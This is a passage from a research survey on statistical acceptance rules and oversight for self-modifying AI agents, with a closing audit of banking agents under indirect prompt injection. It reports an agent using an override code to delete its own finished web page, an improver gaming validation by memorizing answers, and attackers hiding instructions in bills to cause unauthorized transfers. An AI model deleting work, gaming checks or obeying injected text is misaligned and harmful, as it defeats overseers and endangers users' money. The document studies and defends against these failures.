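For example, AHE's improver added a guard against deleting finished files for iteration 5, with an override code so that the agent could still delete a file when necessary. In iteration 7, the agent set up a working web page and then used the override to delete it. The improver then disabled the override for such deletions, and the score peaked in iteration 8.

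Deleting the original guard from the finished harness would leave the later edit with nothing to modify and produce a harness that never existed during the run and might not work. If the system had rejected the guard when it was proposed, the agent would probably have kept deleting its own output, and the improver might have found another remedy. A leave-one-out ablation cannot show what would have happened in that case.

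The difference can determine whether an edit appears helpful or harmful. In the earlier example, the improver might write the prompt rule first, raising the score from 60 to 66, and then the guard, raising it to 69. Removing the rule from the finished agent lowers the score by one point, so the rule appears slightly useful. Without the rule, though, the improver might have written the guard first, reached 68, and spent its second edit on a different problem. If that brought the score to 72, accepting the rule would have lowered the final score by three points.

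An early edit can also be worth more than its removal suggests. Better logging might add nothing to the final score and still have supplied the evidence for every later edit. Shapley credit does not solve this problem, because it averages over the possible orders of adding the finished edits. It does not account for the different edits the improver would have written without the early one.

To measure an edit's effect on the rest of the run, researchers could return to the version saved just before it and continue the evolution several times with the edit and several times without it. They would then compare the final agents on audit tasks. For AHE's guard, each continuation would repeat about half of a 32-hour run, so five with the guard and five without it would take roughly 160 hours. The researchers would also have to decide what counts as leaving the edit out, since the improver might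 propose nearly the same guard in the next round. The measured effect would depend on how long the runs continued, particularly if performance declines as accepted rules accumulate.

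## PACE and the statistics of accepting an edit

Most self-modifying agents keep an edit if it raises the validation score. In *PACE* (June 2026), ZayxShawn calls this rule greedy acceptance and argues that it steadily lets in edits that do nothing. PACE replaces it with a statistical test that each edit must pass.

### Why the greedy rule accepts useless edits

If an edit changes ten of the agent's answers on the validation tasks, and each change is equally likely to turn a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, the edit is useless on average. The score still rises if at least six of the changes correct a wrong answer, which happens in 386 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes, a probability of about 0.38. If the improver proposes twenty such edits, the greedy rule makes between seven and eight false commits on average.

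The loop in Chen and colleagues' example made only about four false commits in 99 tries because it compared every version with the best score so far, which becomes harder to beat. If a loop instead reruns the current agent for each comparison, the twentieth useless edit is as likely to be accepted as the first.

Adding validation tasks helps keep out harmful edits, but not useless ones. A useless edit that changes 100 answers is still accepted 46% of the time, because exact ties become rarer as more answers change. If each change has only a 40% chance of being an improvement, the edit is accepted about one time in six when it changes ten answers, but less than one time in 50 when it changes 100.

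Anyone who runs enough tests will find some apparent successes by chance, a general problem that statisticians call multiple testing. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter the more tests are planned. A self-modifying agent may run indefinitely, so its developers often can't know the number of tests in advance.

### A bet on each changed answer

PACE stands for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation. It runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks, one task at a time, and discards tasks that both versions solve or both fail. For each remaining task, w is 1 if only the new version succeeds and 0 if only the old one does. If the edit is useless, w behaves like a fair coin toss.

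The test then works like a gambler who bets on the new version. It starts with an imaginary stake E = 1 and updates it after every task that is not a tie:

E ← E(1 + λ(2w − 1))

The term 2w − 1 is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and λ is the fraction of the stake at risk. PACE accepts the edit as soon as E ≥ 1/α, where α is the error rate the developer will tolerate. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the edit.

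This limits false commits because every bet on a useless edit is fair. If a very large number of useless edits are tested, and betting on each stops once E reaches 1/α, the average final stake is still 1. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. No stake can fall below zero, so if more than 5% of the edits reached 20, the average would exceed 1. At most 5% of useless edits can therefore be accepted. The same limit applies to edits that make the agent worse, because the bets on them are less than fair.

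The experiments use λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the target is 20. Seven straight wins bring the stake to 17.1, and an eighth takes it past the target to 25.6. After one early loss, nine wins bring the stake only to 19.2, so the edit needs ten. Each further loss requires about 1.7 more wins on average. A loss after eight straight wins would make no difference, because PACE would already have accepted the edit.

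The useless edit with ten changed answers is now accepted only if it wins the first eight, a 1 in 256 chance. Twenty such edits produce an average of 0.08 false commits instead of 7.5. The rate is far below 5% here because ten changes are too few to make up for an early loss. It would rise with more tasks but would not exceed 5%.

An ordinary test fixes the number of tasks in advance. A developer who checks such a test after every task, and stops when the result looks significant, will exceed the test's stated error rate. PACE's limit on the error rate holds no matter when the developer stops, a property statisticians call anytime-valid. ZayxShawn took the mathematics from earlier work on sequential testing and contributed its application to an agent's decision to accept an edit.

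### PACE with and without a real improvement to find

The experiments used three small language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each solved grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark under a system prompt, and a second model proposed one edit to that prompt per round. There were 40 validation problems and 120 audit problems. An edit counted as a false commit if it did not raise accuracy on the audit problems.

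In the controlled regime, the researcher planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so the improver could make one large improvement in each run by removing it. The stochastic regime had no planted improvement, and the agent generated its answers with some randomness, so its validation score fluctuated from run to run. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, averaged over five runs in the controlled regime and three in the stochastic one.

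| Regime and model | Greedy: edits per run | Greedy: false | Greedy: accuracy | PACE: edits per run | PACE: false | PACE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| Controlled, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| Stochastic, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| Stochastic, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
| Stochastic, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | – | 0 |

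In every run of the controlled regime, PACE accepted the planted improvement and no other edit. With the 1.5B model, it stopped early and so used about 18% fewer validation problems than the greedy rule. Its 20-point advantage with the 3B model is weak evidence of higher accuracy, because the greedy runs had a standard deviation of 30 points. Some greedy runs accepted a seriously damaging edit, so ZayxShawn presents PACE's benefit as reliability.

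The planted improvement was easy to find, however, because a gain of 57 or 74 points produces a long series of wins. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks gave the same results as PACE. With a milder handicap worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points without any false commits. The greedy rule recovered all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful. Five correct decisions out of five are also consistent with an actual false-commit rate as high as 45%.

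The stochastic regime shows how often the greedy rule accepts edits because of noise. The audit probably undercounts these false commits, because a useless edit has a good chance of also gaining a little on the 120 audit problems. The damage was much less consistent than the false commits. The weakest model lost about five points, while the 3B model accepted 13 useless edits per run and ended where it had started.

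PACE's 33% rate is based on only one accepted edit for each model, since an average of 0.3 accepted edits over three runs means one edit in total. That edit must have been false, because a rate of 33% fits only if the researcher averaged the rates of the three runs. This regime also cannot distinguish a good rule from one that rejects everything. Another rule in the comparison, which adjusts its strictness over the run, accepted no edits and did just as well.

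Experiments on SVAMP (another set of arithmetic problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) gave similar results. Without a planted gain, the greedy rule accepted 12 to 16 edits per run and PACE accepted none.

### What the 5% guarantee covers

PACE limits the chance of a false commit for each edit, not for the whole run. If twenty useless edits each had a 5% chance of being accepted, there would be one false commit on average and a 64% chance of at least one. With 100 useless edits, at least one false commit would be almost certain. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and reports that correcting for the number of tests made the results worse. The rule that adjusts its strictness over the run missed the planted improvement when α was 0.01.

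The guarantee also assumes that a useless edit is equally likely to win or lose, which is reasonable if the improver knows nothing about the validation tasks. But suppose the agent fails eight of its 40 validation problems, and the improver reads those eight and writes the correct answers into the prompt. The new version then wins on all eight and ties with the old one on the other 32. Eight wins and no losses are exactly enough for PACE to accept the edit, even though it will not help with any new problem.

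Information can also leak without such obvious cheating. If the improver learns which of its edits passed, it can build on whatever happened to suit those 40 problems, and the next test is no longer a series of fair bets. ZayxShawn proves the limit for one candidate at a time and treats the effect of reusing the tasks as an empirical question. The experiments produced few false commits, which is reassuring, but they used small models and an improver that could change only a prompt.

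*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the Statistical Gödel Machine, gives a more precise account of when reuse is safe. The developer first fixes both versions of the agent, the error rate and the number of draws, and only then draws tasks at random from the pool, putting each one back after use. The statistical guarantee then holds however much the improver has learned about the pool, but it covers only the average score on that pool. The edit with the eight memorized answers raises that average by 20 points, so accepting it would be correct. To make a claim about new tasks, the developer must test on new tasks or give a further argument that scores on the pool carry over to them.

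### An error budget for the whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) requires statistical evidence where Schmidhuber required a proof. It limits the chance that a run contains any false commit to a budget δ, for example 5%. Wu and colleagues chose this strict standard because an accepted edit stays in the system, so a single bad one can do lasting damage.

SGM divides the budget among its tests. In the version that the team simulated, the k-th test gets the error rate

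αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

These rates add up to at most δ however many tests there are, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all the terms between the first and last cancel. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within δ for a run of any length, provided that each test is valid. To avoid wasting the budget, SGM first tries each edit on a few tasks and runs a full test only if the result is promising.

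The tests soon become very strict. With an error budget of 5%, the first test gets an error rate of 2.5% and the tenth 0.045%. If SGM placed the same bets as PACE, it would need ten straight wins to accept the first edit and 19 to accept the tenth, while PACE would need eight for each.

Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of control in simulations with known effects. They did 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each of four settings, and the proposed edits included helpful, useless and harmful ones.

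| Result | 5% limit per test | 5% budget for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one false commit | 3.35–3.95% | 0.15–0.20% |
| Runs with a harmful edit | 0–0.05% | 0% |

The whole-run budget cut false commits by about 95%, but nearly all the false commits it prevented were edits with no effect. Harmful edits were already extremely rare with a per-test limit. The whole-run budget also kept out more good edits, so final performance was lower in all four settings.

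The per-test limit also kept the whole run's error rate below 5%, although it doesn't guarantee this. The first trial screened out about two-thirds of the useless edits, and the full test made fewer errors than its stated 5%. PACE may benefit in the same way, since its actual error rate can be far below α, but a much longer run would use up that margin.

A second simulation chose settings for a program that computes integrals. Without a full test, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one harmful change. With a full test, none of the 2,000 runs accepted one under either kind of control. Testing required about nine times as many comparisons and raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%, so false commits can be very common and still have little effect on the final success rate.

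There is less evidence from real machine learning, and Wu and colleagues have withdrawn part of it. The first version of their paper reported a certified gain of 5.5 percentage points for an image classifier, based on 30 paired training runs. A later revision reports an average gain of only 1.5 points for the matched pairs and says the larger figure came from a different baseline. Another image-classification result is no longer listed as certified in the revision, because the lower bounds on the gain were negative.

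The revision replaces them with a short training run in which SGM made two decisions about a classifier's learning rate. The first change won 3,941 of 25,000 paired comparisons and lost 954, with the rest tied, and SGM accepted it. The second had raised the validation score by 0.43 points, so the greedy rule would have accepted it too. In the full test it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, and SGM rejected it. On audit images, it scored only 0.04 points higher than the version already in place. Two decisions about one classifier are too few to measure SGM's error rate.

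### SEA and the value of a control that does nothing

SEA, described by Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, applies a whole-run budget to language-model agents. Its test runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and accepts an edit only if a lower bound on the improvement is high enough. The k-th test gets the error rate

δₖ = δ₀ / (Z k log²(k + 1)), with Z ≈ 3.39

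The constant Z makes the rates add up to exactly δ₀ over an unlimited number of tests. A similar formula with 2 in place of Z would exceed δ₀ by 69%, so a nominal 5% limit would allow 8.5%. Even with the right constant, the limit depends on each test being valid when the agent generates its own edits and changes the data it encounters, which Sengupta calls an open question.

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. To separate the effect of SEA's methods from the effect of the program that runs them, Sengupta used a no-op control, which keeps the surrounding program and its strategy instructions but switches off every method under test. With GPT-5.5, the plain agent solved 28 tasks, the no-op control 29 and the full system 34, five more than the control. With GLM 5.2, the no-op control solved 24 and the full system 28, a gain of four.

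Neither gain is evidence for or against SEA's statistical test for harness edits, because Sengupta had switched the test off in the full system. It took too long, about 90 minutes per round compared with seven for everything else. The full system also searches for better patches within each task and writes its own tests to check them. Both methods can raise the score without any lasting change to the agent. They also made the agent run tests about 50% more often than the control, so the two did not have equal budgets.

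The size of the gains is also uncertain. When the statistical test for harness edits ran without the other methods, it accepted no edits, so the agent kept its original harness. The agent still solved 36 tasks, seven more than the no-op control and two more than the full system. Sengupta attributes this to chance. The comparison runs may instead have helped, because the system can keep a good patch from a harness it has rejected.

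Each score comes from a single run. Every version of the GPT-5.5 agent solved 17 of the tasks, and no version solved ten others. If the remaining 25 are each solved about half the time, the difference between two runs of an identical agent has a standard deviation of about 3.5 tasks. A gain of four or five tasks could therefore easily be due to chance, although it is mildly encouraging that both models improved. Rerunning the no-op control would be the easiest way to measure how much its score varies.

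### The rules compared on newer models

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested the greedy rule, PACE and two versions of SGM's test on newer models with a richer harness. The improver could change how the agent reasoned, stored memories, routed tasks and organized its work. The experiments used two benchmarks of questions about texts (HotpotQA and DROP) and one of programming (APPS), with two models each. Each rule had five runs of 30 rounds on each of the six benchmark-model pairs.

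They also tested their own rule, TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted edits that are seriously harmful. With an overall limit of 30% spread evenly over 30 rounds, the error rate for each test starts at 1%. It rises by one percentage point with each accepted edit, so after four acceptances it equals PACE's 5%. The reasoning is that one bad edit among ten good ones matters less than one bad edit alone. TRUST also asks a language model which edits look promising and gives those easier tests, without exceeding the overall limit.

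| Rule | Average gain (points) | False commits among accepted edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0.0 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

PACE's low rate of false commits thus held for stronger models and for edits to more than prompts. SGM's two tests accepted three edits in total across the experiment. Both tests are cautious by design because they assume little about how scores vary. For example, with 200 tasks and a 5% budget split evenly over 30 rounds, the Hoeffding test would require a measured gain of more than 25 points. The experiment did not include the betting test that SGM's first version used by default, and that test might have accepted more edits.

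TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. In these experiments, it guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted edits will lower the score by ten points or more. TRUST does correct for the reuse of validation tasks, by requiring more evidence before it accepts an edit. On HotpotQA with one model, 23% of accepted edits were false without this correction and 10% with it. However, the correction assumes that reuse inflates a bad edit's score by at most two points, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the right figure from data. The edit that memorized eight answers out of 40 gained 20 points from reuse.

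The most surprising result is that the greedy rule's average gain was slightly higher than PACE's and slightly lower than TRUST's, even though nearly half of the edits it accepted were false. Neither difference is much larger than its standard error. The improver found many real improvements, and the greedy rule accepted far more of them than PACE or TRUST did. PACE and TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability. At their worst, greedy runs fell an average of five points below an earlier peak, while PACE and TRUST runs lost almost nothing.

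How much false commits matter therefore seems to depend on how many good edits the improver finds. PACE finished ahead of the greedy rule on HotpotQA with both models, including the setting where 65% of the greedy rule's accepted edits were false. The greedy rule's largest lead over PACE was 6.5 points, on DROP with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where its false-commit rate was lowest, at 35%.

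## Acceptance rules that require both repair and preservation

PACE accepts an edit if it fixes sufficiently more tasks than it breaks, so an edit that fixes ten tasks and breaks one can pass. Other rules separately require that the edit repair the failures that prompted it and that it preserve what the agent could already do.

### The replay test

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies such an acceptance rule to agents that write new instructions for themselves while they work. After each turn, a judging service scores the agent's progress and coherence from 0 to 1. If these scores stall or drop and a closer check also finds a fault, such as an incorrect tool call, the harness saves the session as a failure. The agent can then inspect the record and write a rule, such as checking a file's path before deleting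 anything. The new rule takes effect immediately on a trial basis, but a program that the agent cannot edit decides whether to keep it for later tasks.

The program decides by replaying old sessions:

1. It selects up to three failures of the kind that prompted the rule. It also selects up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions in which the agent scored well on at least one measure.
2. The agent repeats each session with the new rule in force.
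3. The program compares the new scores with the ones it recorded originally.
4. It keeps the rule if the score that the rule was meant to raise goes up by at least 0.05 in at least one failure, and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

A single fall of that size leads to rejection, however large the repair.

Tayebati and colleagues ran the harness with four models on each of four sets of tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules. Replay settled 803 of them, with 420 kept and 383 rejected. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had fixed the triggering failure but harmed protected behavior. A test of the repair alone would have kept 631 rules, including these 211, a third of the total.

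That share is uncertain, because the harness does not replay the sessions without the new rule for comparison. Because the harness selects bad scores as failures and good scores to protect, chance alone would tend to raise the bad scores and lower the good ones on a second attempt. A replay can also compare 20 scores, four from each of five sessions. If each score had a 2% chance of falling by 0.05 at random, the test would reject a harmless rule about a third of the time. Some of the harm was clearly larger than such noise, including a fall of 0.60 in task completion, but Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeated replays agree.

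The test also misses harm because it checks at most two protected cases per round and does not select those most relevant to the rule. If a rule damages one in ten of the behaviors worth protecting, two randomly chosen cases will miss the damage 81% of the time. A 95% chance of detecting it would require 29 cases. The protected cases also come only from sessions in which something went wrong. The 420 rules that passed may therefore include many harmful ones.

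### The weaker fallback

If the harness cannot replay sessions, or if three attempts are inconclusive, it monitors the next three sessions instead. It keeps the rule if the triggering failure stops or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. This forward trial has no protected cases, so it cannot detect harm to other behavior.

Useless rules can also pass easily. When the harness has no earlier sessions to estimate the failure rate from, it sets the rate to 100%, so one clean session out of three is enough for a rule to pass. A useless rule aimed at a failure that occurs in half of all sessions would pass seven times in eight. On Terminal-Bench, where a replay would have required rebuilding the task's environment, the harness kept all 70 rules the agents proposed.

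Agents with the harness had higher average task scores than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, by 0.004 to 0.146. Only two of the differences were statistically significant on their own, but such a consistent direction is unlikely to be due to chance. These results are evidence for the whole package of monitoring, feedback and rules, which cost 1.72 times as much to run. Measuring what the acceptance test contributes would require comparing this harness with one that keeps every rule immediately. Tayebati and colleagues did not run that version, and they call it the primary missing comparison.

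### How accepted rules accumulate

In the longest runs, on AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness's advantage over the unmodified agent shrank as rules accumulated.

| Quarter of the run | Advantage in average score |
|---|---|
| First | +0.017 |
| Second | +0.009 |
| Third | +0.006 |
| Fourth | −0.016 |

The average number of active rules rose from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last. Every rule the harness kept had passed its own test, but the rules may have given conflicting guidance, or their growing number may have distracted the agent. By the last quarter, the agent was reading about 2.5 times as much text per turn as the unmodified agent.

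The evidence for a real decline is moderate. Tayebati and colleagues report this breakdown for five runs, three of which improved over time. The decline has a p-value of 0.02, but the chance of at least one result that extreme in five runs is about 10%. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 to 47 rules on the same tasks without a clear decline.

If the rules did cause the decline, no test of single rules could have prevented it. The advantage fell by 0.033 while the collection grew by 57 rules, an average of about 0.0006 per rule, and the test does not count losses smaller than 0.05. A second check in the harness replays all the saved cases with every active rule in force, but it has the same threshold and covers only those cases, so it can miss a small loss spread over many tasks. Comparing the full collection with smaller ones on audit tasks would be more informative, although interactions between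 rules make it as hard to attribute a loss to particular rules as to attribute a gain.

### Weighing repairs against losses

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* sets out a more permissive condition. An edit may do harm on tasks that the agent used to solve, as long as its gains elsewhere are larger. The theory works with expected reward, which for a pass-or-fail task is the agent's chance of success, and uses three quantities:

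- **Z** is the share of tasks that the current agent fails.
- **L** is the contribution of failed tasks to the overall gain. It equals Z times the average change in expected reward on those tasks.
- **D** is the average size of the change on retained tasks, which are the ones the agent already solves. It counts rises and falls alike.

An agent may solve the same task on one run and fail it on the next. Such a task belongs partly to each group, in proportion to how often the agent fails it. The main result is a lower bound:

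overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

The bound assumes that every change on retained tasks is a loss. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks. An edit raises its success rate on those tasks by an average of 20 points, so L is 8 points. The edit also changes the success rate on retained tasks by an average of 5 points, up or down, which can lower the overall rate by at most 3 points. The agent therefore gains at least 5 points overall, and 11 if every change on retained tasks is an improvement.

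Developers can only estimate L, D and Z. The theory's acceptance rule accepts an edit only if L is above a set minimum, D is below a set maximum, and the bound stays positive after an allowance for measurement error. If each step meets the theory's sampling conditions, the guaranteed gains from successive edits add up, except with a small probability that the developer sets. A long series of accepted edits then cannot lead to the kind of decline that Tayebati and colleagues observed. The guarantee requires validation tasks that represent everything users ask for, and it needs an added correction if user demand changes.

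The rule also stops working when an agent becomes very good. If an agent solves 96% of its tasks, no edit can gain more than 4 points. If the rule allows an average change of 5 points on retained tasks, its calculation must include a possible loss of 4.8 points, so even a perfect edit would fail. A second version of the rule avoids this by estimating each edit's actual losses instead of using the maximum, but it still needs more evaluation as the remaining gains shrink.

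### Good edits that a strict rule rejects

The theory's data-science experiment, in which a cautious rule rejected many useful edits, used the DS-1000 benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini edited a harness in three ways: independently, by revising drafts after reading records of their runs, and by revising them with pass-or-fail results as well. It did this in four contexts, each with its own 48 validation tasks and 56 audit tasks. The main target was an L of at least 0.05 and a D of at most 0.50.

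| Method | Outputs | Met main target on audit | Accepted | Met stricter target on audit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 96 | 37 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Revision without results | 96 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Revision with results | 96 | 33 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Of the 288 edits, 95 met the main target on the audit tasks, but the rule accepted only two. The edits came in 72 groups of four, and the loop could adopt at most one edit from each group. In 45 groups at least one edit met the audit target, so the loop kept its old harness in 43 groups that contained a promising replacement.

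The audit was more careful than the Self-Healing Harness's replay test. The researchers ran both the old and new agents three more times on every audit task, so a task the old agent had failed through bad luck would not look like a repair. Even so, some of the 95 edits probably met the target by chance. When the researchers examined the three strongest candidates more closely, only one met the target with high confidence.

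The rule had rejected that candidate, which succeeded in 89 of 168 audit runs, compared with 56 for the old agent. The candidate fixed seven of the 48 validation tasks, or 14.6%, but the lower confidence limit was 3.8%, and the rule required at least 5%. An edit had to fix at least nine of the 48 tasks to pass this part of the test. If the candidate had fixed 14 of 96 tasks, the same proportion, it would have passed. The loop rejected this edit because it had too few validation tasks, and it could have recovered the edit by testing near misses further.

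The main target was also too loose to guarantee an overall gain. In that candidate's context, the old agent failed 39 of the 56 audit tasks. An edit with a D of 0.50 on the other 17 could lose up to 0.15 of all the audit tasks, so L would have to exceed 0.15, but the target required only 0.05. The stricter target, an L of at least 0.10 and a D of at most 0.25, would guarantee a gain in that context. Twenty-six outputs met it on the audit tasks, but the rule accepted none of them.

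### A cap on capacity

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, aim to preserve a different property, the agent's ability to generalize from limited data. An agent that can keep adding answers to its memory can eventually reproduce any set of validation answers, as the edit with eight memorized answers did on a small scale.

Wang and colleagues measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. Predictors that label a number "high" if it exceeds some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any single number either way but cannot label the smaller of two numbers "high" and the larger "low." They prove that learning guarantees valid for any source of data still hold after self-modification only if the family of all predictors the agent might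 reach has a finite VC dimension.

Their acceptance rule, the two-gate policy, has two requirements:

- **Validation.** The error rate on the validation tasks falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity.** The new version stays within a family of predictors that the developer chose in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

The developer sets ε so that, with high probability, the validation error of every predictor in the family is within ε of its true error. The old version may then look worse than it is by ε, and the new one better by ε. A measured improvement of 2ε + τ therefore implies a true improvement of at least τ. Because this covers the whole family at once, the agent can reuse the same validation tasks for any number of edits, which PACE's guarantee does not allow. (The reliable self-evolution theory calls its own rule "Two-Gate" too, but that rule has no capacity cap.)

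This approach requires a very large number of validation tasks. If an agent can edit only a page of 1,000 one-byte characters, there are about 2^8000 possible pages, and a standard bound for finite families requires about 277,000 validation tasks to bring ε down to 10 percentage points. Even then, the policy would accept only edits with a measured gain of more than 20 percentage points.

The policy also rests on assumptions that few agents meet. The training and validation tasks must be independent draws from one unchanging source, and the developer must fix the family and the thresholds before seeing any validation results. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues note that if the agent may edit the gates, something else has to guard those edits, and they leave this problem open. They acknowledge that developers lack good ways to compute the capacity of a system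 that changes several of its parts at once. The validation gate uses average error, so the policy does not protect individual tasks from regressions.

### Undoing an accepted edit

Every acceptance rule lets some bad edits through, so developers also need a way to remove them later. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes an edit permanent only if it comes with a working recovery procedure.

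Undoing an edit often requires information that the edited harness no longer contains. If an edit changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the recovery procedure must save the 30 beforehand. If there was no time limit before the edit, it must delete the new setting. EvoUndo therefore applies and undoes each edit in many simulated versions of the harness and checks whether the original state returns. An edit must pass in all ten development versions and in at least 19 of the 20 versions in each of two hidden sets.

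A language model proposed one edit for each of 600 tasks, and 478 of the edits made the requested change to the harness. Sah and colleagues call these 478 edits capability-improving, although they did not measure whether the edits raised an agent's benchmark score. 197 of them (41%) failed the recoverability check.

Much of this failure occurred because the original commands for writing recovery procedures were too limited. They could not, for example, restore files or the order of middleware. A program with full information could recover only 48 of the 197 edits with these commands, but 191 with a larger set. The language model recovered none with the original commands when it received general feedback, and 180 with the larger set. The 41% therefore mostly reflects missing commands, since few of the edits were impossible to undo in principle.

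A simpler method worked better still. Sah and colleagues tested whether each method could remove one edit while keeping a legitimate later change.

| Method | Later change to a different part | Later change to the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole harness from a saved copy | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the parts the edit changed | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo's recovery procedures | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

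EvoUndo never succeeded where the partial copy failed. Sah and colleagues intend it for cases where a developer cannot save and restore the affected parts directly, but they have not shown that it does better in those cases.

Restoring the whole harness always failed because it also erased the later change. Even a selective rollback may leave behind edits that the improver wrote in response to the removed edit. A developer must also know which edit to remove, which is hard if performance declines gradually under 70 rules that each passed their own test.

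Rollback also cannot reverse what the agent did outside the harness while the edit was in force. EvoUndo does not model third-party services or processes that the harness does not manage. If a bad rule led an agent to send an email or issue a refund, deleting the rule only prevents the agent from doing it again. Someone has to deal with the consequences separately, for example by sending a correction or asking for the money back.

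## Banking agents audited for capability and security

PACE and the Self-Healing Harness judge an edit by how well the agent does its tasks. An agent with access to a bank account could pass either test and still become more vulnerable to theft. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, published in August 2026, two independent researchers therefore ran two checks on each modified agent. One measured how well it did ordinary banking tasks, and the other measured what happened to the account when an outsider tried to hijack the agent.

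The outsider can attack the agent only through text. Banking tools return material that other people can write, such as bills and payment descriptions, and the outsider can hide instructions in it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

### Three methods with the same training records

The experiments used the banking tasks from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for such attacks. It simulates a bank with 11 tools, 16 kinds of user task and nine attack goals. The researchers compared three methods of self-modification, all of which add text to the agent's prompt and leave the model's weights alone:

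- **SkillOpt** maintains one document of advice. The improver proposes up to four edits after reading records of earlier runs, and a validation test decides whether to adopt the new document.
- **Agent Workflow Memory (AWM)** turns successful runs into step-by-step workflows and inserts all of them into the prompt.
- **ReasoningBank** stores up to three lessons from each run, including failed runs. For a new task, it retrieves the lessons from the most similar past run.

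The researchers wrote six variants of each kind of task, with different wording and details. Two variants supplied training runs, one was used in SkillOpt's validation test, and three were audit tasks. A program blocked access to the audit tasks until every edit was final. Four kinds of task supplied no training runs.

An unmodified agent running on Qwen 3.7 Flash first produced 22 training runs, none of which contained an attack. All three methods received identical copies of these records, so no method could gain an advantage from better records. The researchers then repeated the whole procedure twice with fresh training runs, which gave three independent lineages for each method. Each lineage had only one round of self-modification, so the experiment cannot show whether the effects build up over repeated rounds.

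### Auditing the checkers

Before running any model, the researchers tested the 16 checkers that decide whether an agent has completed a task. They ran each checker on a correct final state and up to five wrong ones, such as one where the wrong person had been paid or the agent had done nothing. Four checkers accepted a wrong state. Two of them could count a payment already in the records as the agent's work, one didn't check who received the money, and one accepted everything. The researchers repaired three and dropped the fourth, leaving 15 kinds of task.

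A faulty checker does more damage to a self-modifying agent than to an ordinary one, because the self-modifying agent also learns from the checker's results. If a checker marks a run as successful when it paid the wrong person, AWM can turn that run into a workflow for later payments.

Such faults are common. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of the failure verdicts audited across five benchmarks were wrong. Checker audits can be cheap. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), language models found 12 faults in a scientific benchmark that the benchmark's authors then confirmed, and an audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15.

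The banking researchers audited the suite's checkers but not its tools, and a sound checker can still give a misleading score if a tool is faulty. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found a faulty tool in the same suite. It can make a scheduled payment recurring, but when asked to stop the payment recurring, it leaves it recurring and still reports success. They identified three of the 16 tasks whose scores might depend on this fault, though they did not show that it had changed any score.

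### What each audit found

The capability audit used 135 ordinary runs per method, and the security audit used 405 attacked runs. "Utility" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Gains and regressions come from comparing each run with the unmodified agent's run on the same task.

| Agent | Utility | Gains | Regressions | Attack success | Unauthorized changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
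| Unmodified | 0.741 | – | – | 0.496 | 0.583 |
| SkillOpt | 0.837 | 23 | 10 | 0.530 | 0.685 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.859 | 25 | 9 | 0.474 | 0.595 |
| AWM, original format | 0.319 | 14 | 71 | 0.195 | 0.217 |
| AWM, corrected format | 0.756 | 18 | 16 | 0.575 | 0.714 |

An attack succeeds if it achieves the attacker's chosen goal. To find changes the user did not authorize, a program carries out the correct solution from the same starting state and compares the final account with the agent's. It checks transfers, recipients, amounts, scheduled payments and account details.

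SkillOpt raised utility by 9.6 points, but unauthorized changes rose by 10.2 points, three times as much as attack success did. Attack success doesn't count runs in which the agent changes the account in some other way. There were 62 such runs with SkillOpt and 35 with the unmodified agent. Some may be the agent's own mistakes, since the program flags a wrong amount whatever its cause. Unauthorized transfers rose from 31.9% to 41.2% of attacked runs, while wrong amounts and substituted recipients became less common.

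SkillOpt's own validation test had accepted the new document in all three lineages. That test used only ordinary tasks, so it could not penalize an edit for increasing the risk of attack.

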